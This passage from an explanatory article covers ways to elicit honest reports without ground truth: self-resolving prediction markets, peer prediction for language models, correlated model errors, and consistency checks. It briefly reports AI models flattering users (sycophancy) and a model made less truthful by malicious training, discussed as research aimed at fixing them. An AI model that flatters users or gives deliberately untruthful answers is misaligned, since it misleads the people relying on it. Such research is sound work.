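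*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the serum to train models not to flatter users. It describes how the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero when everybody already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons.

Both methods could help a test maker collect honest reports in a county without a newspaper, but someone would still have to go and look at the road.

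### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, extended the idea to forecasts. A self-resolving market pays traders without anyone deciding what happened:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds one of their own.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. If this is 4%, the market lasts for 25 traders on average.
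3. The last trader's forecast becomes the reference, because that trader has seen everyone else's.
4. Earlier traders gain if they moved the forecast closer to the reference than the previous trader had left it, and lose if they moved it away.
5. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead.

If *q* is a trader's forecast, *q*₀ the one before it and *r* the reference, then:

Payment = *r* × ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

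A trader who moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70 gains 0.17 units if the market ends at 0.80 and loses 0.17 units if it ends at 0.40. The organiser can choose how many dollars each unit is worth.

The flat fee prevents traders from profiting by misleading the next trader. Suppose a trader believes that an event has a 49% chance, and the next trader knows almost nothing. If the next trader's forecast were the reference, the first could say 99%, wait for the other to copy it and earn more than by being honest. With enough well-informed traders between the first trader and the reference forecast, their evidence outweighs the false report.

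Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each trader if the others are honest and five assumptions hold:

- Traders are rational and care only about their expected payment.
- They start with the same beliefs about the event and about what evidence people might see.
- Different evidence leads a trader to a different probability.
- Traders' pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given the outcome.
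- Every trader has some useful evidence, but nobody has overwhelming evidence.

News easily violates the independence assumption. If 25 traders all read the same report from Beit Shemesh, they share one piece of evidence, and the last forecast may be no better than the first.

Traders can also settle on a false answer. If everyone expects everyone else to say 0.9 regardless of the evidence, nobody gains by saying anything different. This is unattractive because every trader after the first earns nothing. But if the market opens at 0.5 and all traders swap "Yes" and "No", they earn as much as honest traders would, because the formula treats the two answers alike. Traders are unlikely to do this by accident, but a group with money on the same question elsewhere would have a reason to arrange it.

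Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their market on real traders. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, discusses a conventional market on whether scientific findings would replicate. After delays, researchers settled that market at its final prices. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the survey notes that this is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments.

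### When the participants are language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A model's answer earns a high score if it helps a separate, possibly much weaker model predict the other participants' answers. In one experiment, the researchers took a model that malicious training had made less truthful and trained it further on these scores. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model that calculated the scores was about sixty times smaller.

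The theory behind this requires either participants with the same starting beliefs or a large and diverse pool. Fifteen language models may be less diverse than they seem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A scoring method that rewards agreement could penalise the only model with the correct answer.

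Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. On recent news, models may also have relied on the same faulty article, as happens with circular labels.

### Choosing which answers to verify

Consistency checks can give an early warning, although these methods cannot supply a label. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so a developer can find contradictions in a model's forecasts now. Andrews and Sarkar found three to four times as much inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of share returns two, five and ten years ahead as in its next-day forecasts.

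The checks can also help test makers choose which answers to have people verify, which is expensive. Suppose a chatbot has answered 1,000 questions about recent events, 100 of the answers are wrong, and a test maker can afford to have journalists verify 100. Verifying 100 answers chosen at random would find about 10 errors. If the checks flag 100 answers, and errors are three times as common among those as among the rest, verifying the flagged answers would find 25.

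The other 75 wrong answers would still pass the checks, so the journalists should spend some of their time on a random sample of the unflagged answers.
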